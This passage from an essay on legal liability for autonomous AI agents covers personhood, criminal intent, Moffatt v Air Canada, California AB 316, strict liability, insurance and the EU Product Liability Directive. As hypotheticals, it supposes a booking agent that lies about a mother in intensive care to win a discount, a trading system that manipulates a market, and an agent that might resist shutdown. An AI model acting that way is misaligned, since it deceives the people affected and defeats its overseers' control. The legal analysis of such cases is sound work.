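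It is also unclear how to punish a machine. Kolt points out that AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so fines and prison may not deter them. Developers could try to train agents to value them, but an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its customer, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

If an artificial agent were made a legal person, it would have no money to pay its victims until somebody gave it assets. A developer could give its agent $1,000 and tell victims to sue the agent. Something like this may already be possible, because Gervais and Nay say that in several American states an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue the company, but its owners would normally risk only what they had put in.

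Corporate personhood works as well as it does partly because people run corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan traces nonhuman legal persons from Roman associations to the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river. She argues that all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find and hold accountable. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing such agents.

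Asaro nevertheless calls legal personhood "the easier problem". He means the personhood of machines that have actually become legal and moral agents, not a fictitious status given to today's machines. Some or all of existing liability law might apply directly to such agents, because they could understand a duty and answer for breaking it. He admits that the questions about copies and punishment would remain, but these concern how to apply liability law to a defendant. Until machines become such agents, there may be no defendant to apply it to.

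In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for something more limited than full personhood: companies should design AI agents to obey the law, and the agents should be treated as legal actors that have duties without necessarily having rights. This could help with vicarious liability, because an employer normally pays only if the employee has done something wrongful, and it is awkward to say that of a machine with no duties. If the booking agent had its own duty not to deceive, its lie would breach that duty, and a court could make the principal pay. The agent would still have no money, so the hotel would need a rule that makes a person or a company pay.

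### Criminal intent

Strict and vicarious liability can make blameless people pay compensation, but serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, or at least criminal negligence. Criminal liability is therefore easy to assign when someone deliberately uses an AI to commit fraud. It is harder to assign in an example from Gervais and Nay, where a trading system works out for itself how to manipulate a market, because there may be no programmer or user who intended that.

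Gervais and Nay suggest that prosecutors look at the decision to deploy the system. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a reckless defendant need not have foreseen the precise harm. As evidence accumulates about how agents behave, developers will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk. Courts may also treat a deliberate refusal to investigate as knowledge. A developer that ignored repeated warnings would then be much more exposed to criminal liability than the customer who wanted help sleeping. Gervais and Nay also suggest narrow offences of creating an unjustifiable risk through deployment, even if no harm follows, but they would keep criminal law as a last resort.

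Ayres and Balkin would go further and replace questions about intent with a standard of reasonableness for the people who design, maintain and use AI. They argue that the law requires proof of intent largely to protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. This is fairly convincing for defamation, one of their two main examples, where the usual remedy is money, but much less so for crimes punished by prison, since a human would serve the sentence.

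### "The AI did it" as a defence

Air Canada tried a simple version of Asaro's second premise as a defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

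The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required more than a wrong answer from the chatbot. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada told the tribunal very little about how the chatbot worked. A company with good testing records might have argued more strongly that it had taken reasonable care. The decision also does not bind other courts.

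California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

A related question is who counts as the speaker when an AI writes text for the public. In June 2026 a German court ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. A company whose search engine only lists links can say that other people wrote the pages, but this is harder to say of a summary that its own system wrote. Gervais and Nay discuss *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), in which a US federal appeals court treated the platform's recommendation of a video as the platform's own expressive activity. They think the argument is even stronger when an AI generates the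 content.

A victim can still lose when this defence is barred. If the hotel sued in California, the company that built the booking agent could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the lie and that it had tested the agent sensibly. In a negligence claim the hotel would have to prove fault, so AB 316 blocks a defence based on Asaro's second premise but allows one based on his first.

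The hotel would also have to prove causation. The company might blame the customer for telling the agent to get the discount by any means, or it might blame another developer. Ayres and Balkin point out that one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant that controls a system but cannot explain what the system did. That would help the hotel considerably, but AB 316 does not require courts to do so.

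## The remedies Asaro weighs and what lawmakers have chosen

Asaro's requirements for a good scheme are, in essence, that those who carry the liability should understand and control what happens, victims should be adequately compensated, and useful innovation should remain possible. These requirements conflict. Making a large company pay for all the harm is good for victims, but the company may have had little control over what happened, and it may stop selling the product. Asaro reviews joint and several liability, strict liability and insurance as remedies.

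### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. Suppose a developer sells a robot lawnmower, a hobbyist installs his own navigation software on it, and the mower injures a neighbour, causing $1 million in losses. A court finds the developer 20% at fault and the hobbyist 80%, but the hobbyist has no money. If each owed only their own share, the neighbour would collect $200,000 and bear the other $800,000 herself. Under joint and several liability, she collects the full $1 million from the developer. The developer can then claim $800,000 from the hobbyist, but he cannot pay, so the developer bears five times its share.

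The rule compensates victims well as long as one of the liable parties is rich. Asaro objects that manufacturers would make their products harder to modify, which would stifle the open-source and do-it-yourself communities he regards as a powerful source of innovation. He also admits that members of these communities often can't pay for the harm their products do to others. Many American states have limited the rule, for example to defendants who bear more than half the fault. Such a limit would protect the lawnmower's developer but again leave the neighbour $800,000 short.

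Medical implants provide some evidence for Asaro's fear. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe how Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million. Its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022) later studied the episode in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* and found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

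A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to thousands of other businesses is in a position rather like DuPont's. DuPont's expense came from defending the lawsuits. No court made it pay for Vitek's share of the harm, so a different rule for dividing damages might not have helped much. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials that take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants. A similar exemption would suit AI less well, because the model's own behaviour may have caused the harm.

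### Strict liability and the animal analogy

Strict liability for a machine would usually fall on its manufacturer or owner. The victim would no longer have to show that a careful company would have foreseen the harm, which would remove much of the difficulty in Asaro's first premise.

Asaro discusses a proposal by the roboticists Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009) to treat robots like animals. The owner of a dog or horse, unlike the keeper of a tiger, is traditionally liable only if they were careless or knew the animal was dangerous. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) quotes the roboticists' rule for semi-autonomous machines, which makes the owner liable for "negligent supervision", as with a domesticated animal. In a 2010 follow-up paper, they distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for the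 dangerous ones, as with dangerous dogs.

Asaro asks how anyone could tell that an advanced AI is "appropriately domesticated, and stays that way". People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, whereas a new model may have a track record of only a few weeks, and an update can change it overnight. He adds that the person designated as liable may not know how much the machine can change itself, so the scheme fails his test of understanding and control.

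Animal law offers a partial solution. At common law, an owner who knows that a particular dog is dangerous is strictly liable for the harm it does from then on. Courts could similarly treat an AI agent as domesticated until it does something dangerous, and then make whoever is responsible for it pay for later harm of that kind without proof of fault. This might work better for software than for dogs, because one copy's dangerous behavior is evidence about all the other copies. But the first victim would still have to prove carelessness, and a very capable agent could do enormous damage the first time.

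The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think the analogy between robots and animals is misleading. They argue that people create every part of a robot, including the circuits and the code, while an animal's owner only trains something natural. They would still hold manufacturers liable, but because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, replies that teams build robots from existing parts that nobody fully understands, and that some software is opaque even to experts. He also notes that we could control animals much more than we do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. We don't expect farmers to do this, mainly because it would be cruel.

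Danaher seems right about knowledge, especially now that developers train large language models whose behaviour they often can't explain. But Johnson and Verdicchio point out that a dog has an owner and no manufacturer, a difference that matters more for liability. If a court applied the animal rule to the booking agent that lied about a mother in intensive care, the hotel would probably have to sue the customer who sent it, even though she can't inspect or retrain it. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that many scholars prefer strict product liability for AI failures because it puts the cost on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, and users often can't detect or fix a defect.

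### Would strict liability slow adoption?

Asaro's main objection to strict liability is that those who face "a large and uncertain risk" will be less likely to make or use the technology, or may soon go out of business. He expects strict liability to work only where profits are large enough to attract big companies, as in financial trading, self-driving cars and robots for medical care.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) reach a more optimistic conclusion from a formal model in *Liability for robots II*. Under their "manufacturer residual liability" rule, operators and victims bear the losses caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for every other accident that results from a robot's decisions, even if the robot was not defective.

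In the model, expected accident losses are *wzpL/r*, where *L* is the loss from an accident, *p* is the risk given how careful the operator and victim are, *w* and *z* are their activity levels, and *r* is the manufacturer's spending on research. Research makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. With everything else fixed, the best level of research minimises *r* + *wzpL/r*, which gives *r* = √(*wzpL*).

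Suppose expected accident losses are 100/*r* million dollars when the manufacturer spends *r* million dollars on research. If it spends $5 million, accidents cost $20 million and the total is $25 million. If it spends $10 million, accidents cost $10 million and the total falls to $20 million. If it spends $20 million, accidents cost $5 million and the total rises back to $25 million. Spending $10 million therefore gives the lowest total, and a manufacturer that pays for accidents will choose it because its own costs equal the total.

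In this model, a manufacturer that doesn't pay for accidents has little reason to spend money on safety. Customers won't pay extra for a safer robot, since a careful operator owes nothing however dangerous the robot is. Negligence law doesn't help much, because courts can't directly know that $10 million was the right amount to spend on safety. Once manufacturers pay for accidents, prices reflect the cost of those accidents, and safer robots become cheaper than dangerous ones. Operators may then use robots too much, because they no longer pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. The manufacturer can correct this by charging a fee for each mile or operation.

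Guerra and colleagues compare this with the economist Steven Shavell's proposal that manufacturers pay damages to the state. They would rather the damages go to victims, partly because victims who get nothing have no reason to sue.

The model does not refute Asaro. It assumes a human operator with some control, which excludes the fully autonomous robots that are his main concern. That exclusion may not matter much, since without an operator the manufacturer is the main party left whose precautions count. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the manufacturer can weigh its research spending against its expected losses. A company that can't tell whether to expect losses of $10 million or $1 billion cannot do this. Guerra and colleagues also predict that manufacturers would lease robots, set expiry dates and record how customers use them. They see these practices as advantages, but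 the resulting products would be quite close to the locked-down ones that Asaro fears.

The empirical evidence is mixed. Galasso and Luo offer a simple model in which liability encourages innovations that are safer than existing products and discourages riskier ones. They also review the main studies:

- Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Firms with higher expected liability insurance costs did more research and development, except where those costs were very high.
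- Galasso and Luo's own study of American states from 1985 to 2005 found that caps on some malpractice damages went with 15% fewer medical device patents. Doctors who face less liability apparently want fewer devices that reduce risk. The caps did not seem to affect the highest-quality patents.

More recently, Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits over medical devices reduced launches of new devices in the same category, but did not slow patenting and seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

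These findings are good evidence against the simple view that liability slows innovation, but weaker evidence against Asaro, who worries about liability that is both large and hard to predict. The DuPont case and the exception in Viscusi and Moore both support him. None of the studies is about AI.

Carmakers today pay for few of the accidents that human drivers cause. If a carmaker sold a self-driving car that had a tenth as many accidents and accepted liability for all of them, it would probably pay more than it does now, even though the total cost to society would fall by 90%. It would have to recover the money from buyers, who would save on insurance. Volvo's willingness to accept full responsibility suggests that it thought this manageable. But Volvo is a large company in one of the profitable fields where Asaro expected strict liability to work, so we can't infer from its example what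 a small developer would do.

### Insurance

Insurance would turn a rare, large loss into a small regular payment, but only if the insurer can estimate how often the loss will occur. Suppose an accident costs $50,000. If an AI agent causes one accident in every million tasks, the expected cost is $0.05 a task. If it causes one in every ten thousand, the expected cost is $5 a task. An agent that earns $2 a task would be very profitable at the first accident rate but would lose money at the second.

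It takes a lot of data to tell these cases apart. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes *n* tasks without an accident, we can be about 95% confident that its accident rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 accident-free tasks, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If the agent then learns something new or gets a new model, the old record may no longer apply. Insurance therefore does not avoid the problem of unpredictability, as Asaro anticipates when he says that insurers will probably need some way to impose or assure predictability in the machines themselves.

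Identical copies create another difficulty for insurers. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $50,000 accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If instead a single flaw makes every copy fail together in one year out of a hundred, the average is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in the year of the failure.

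In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This cover requires a measured level of performance to compare against, which fits Asaro's point about predictability. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, so a business's ordinary policy may not cover its chatbot.

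AI providers and their customers can also divide the risk by contract. Gabison and Xian suggest that they do this once lawmakers and courts have clarified who is liable to begin with. They say that providers may resist liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems. Such a contract is sensible for the provider and the customer, but the hotel isn't a party to it.

Asaro concedes that catastrophic risks may be unmanageable under any of these schemes. A company can't pay more than it has, so a $1 trillion judgment deters a company worth $10 billion no more than a $10 billion judgment would. Governments have sometimes made separate rules for very large or politically sensitive risks. Nuclear treaties make a plant's operator strictly liable, require insurance and usually allow a cap on liability. A 1986 US law limits vaccine makers' liability and compensates injured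 people without requiring proof of fault. Both arrangements make compensation more certain, but limits on liability also weaken the incentive to be careful, so both need safety regulation as well.

### Asaro's four options

Asaro ends with four options. Society could prohibit autonomous agents and lose their benefits. It could permit them and accept that some victims will get nothing, which he thinks would eventually cause a backlash. It could impose heavy liability, which would limit innovation to the most profitable fields. Or it could rethink the underlying legal concepts, which he prefers.

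Asaro favors different remedies for different uses. In later comments in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, he said that a good start would be to prohibit automated decisions to use lethal force and to manage the safety risks of beneficial systems.

Asaro prefers to rethink the concepts partly because he thinks strict liability manages autonomy in an "ad hoc" way without explaining it. He makes the same complaint about proposals to build accountability into complex systems. But none of his three tests requires a theory of autonomy. For centuries, courts have made people who keep tigers pay for the harm the animals cause, without deciding what kind of agent a tiger is. If a rule gave fair notice, compensated victims and left room for innovation, it is hard to see why being ad hoc would be a flaw.

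### The European Union's choice

The European Union has chosen a limited form of the third option. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), developers of software, including AI systems, are manufacturers and are liable without fault for harm from defects, whether the software comes on a device or through the cloud. In the United States, courts are still deciding whether software is a product.

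The rules on later changes address much of Asaro's worry about machines that keep learning. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a faulty update or a missing security update can then lead to liability. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after release when they decide whether it is defective. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Asaro feared that nobody would be liable in almost exactly this case.

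Victims still have to prove a defect and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them.

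One of the defences also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than showing reasonable care. The maker of a learning robot might argue that nobody could have known what it would learn, but the victim can answer that the defect was the absence of limits on what it could learn, and that engineers could have discovered this before release. Member states may also depart from this defence, so the same unforeseeable harm could lead to compensation in one country but not in another. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

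The Directive's rule on open source meets Asaro's concern about hobbyists. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for its defects and the volunteer who wrote it is not. But someone injured by a non-commercial program that no company has built into a product has no claim under the Directive.

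The largest gap concerns the kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council limited compensation to natural persons, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They excluded property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely economic loss. The hotel would get nothing for the $80 it lost to the booking agent, nor would Hugging Face for the break-in. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand must pay for harm to people but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer. Since many of today's agents book, buy and trade, lost money may well be the most common harm they cause.

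The Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Products that reached the market earlier stay under the previous rules.

Member states also have to pass their own laws by December 9, and many were running late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until national law implements a directive, a victim generally can't rely on it against a private company.

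### The withdrawn directive and proposals in Congress

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims easier by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Victims would still have had to establish fault, but the proposal could have helped with losses that the product rules exclude.

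The 2026 test incidents revived the debate. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, introduces an interview with Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left, as people were asking who is responsible for harm during testing. The product rules probably don't cover such harm, because a model under test is not yet on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members called for a new liability act in October, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, was enough. The AI Act can require precautions and punish companies that ignore them, but it is not a compensation scheme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam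 Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

American federal law is closer to Asaro's permissive option, although states have begun to act, as California did with AB 316. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would move federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish information about how it works and where it fails.

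Under the RISE Act, the doctor would remain responsible for using the AI competently. The Act partly meets Asaro's demand that those who are liable understand the risk. It does less to give doctors control over that risk, because a doctor who reads about a model's weaknesses can decline to use it but can't fix it.
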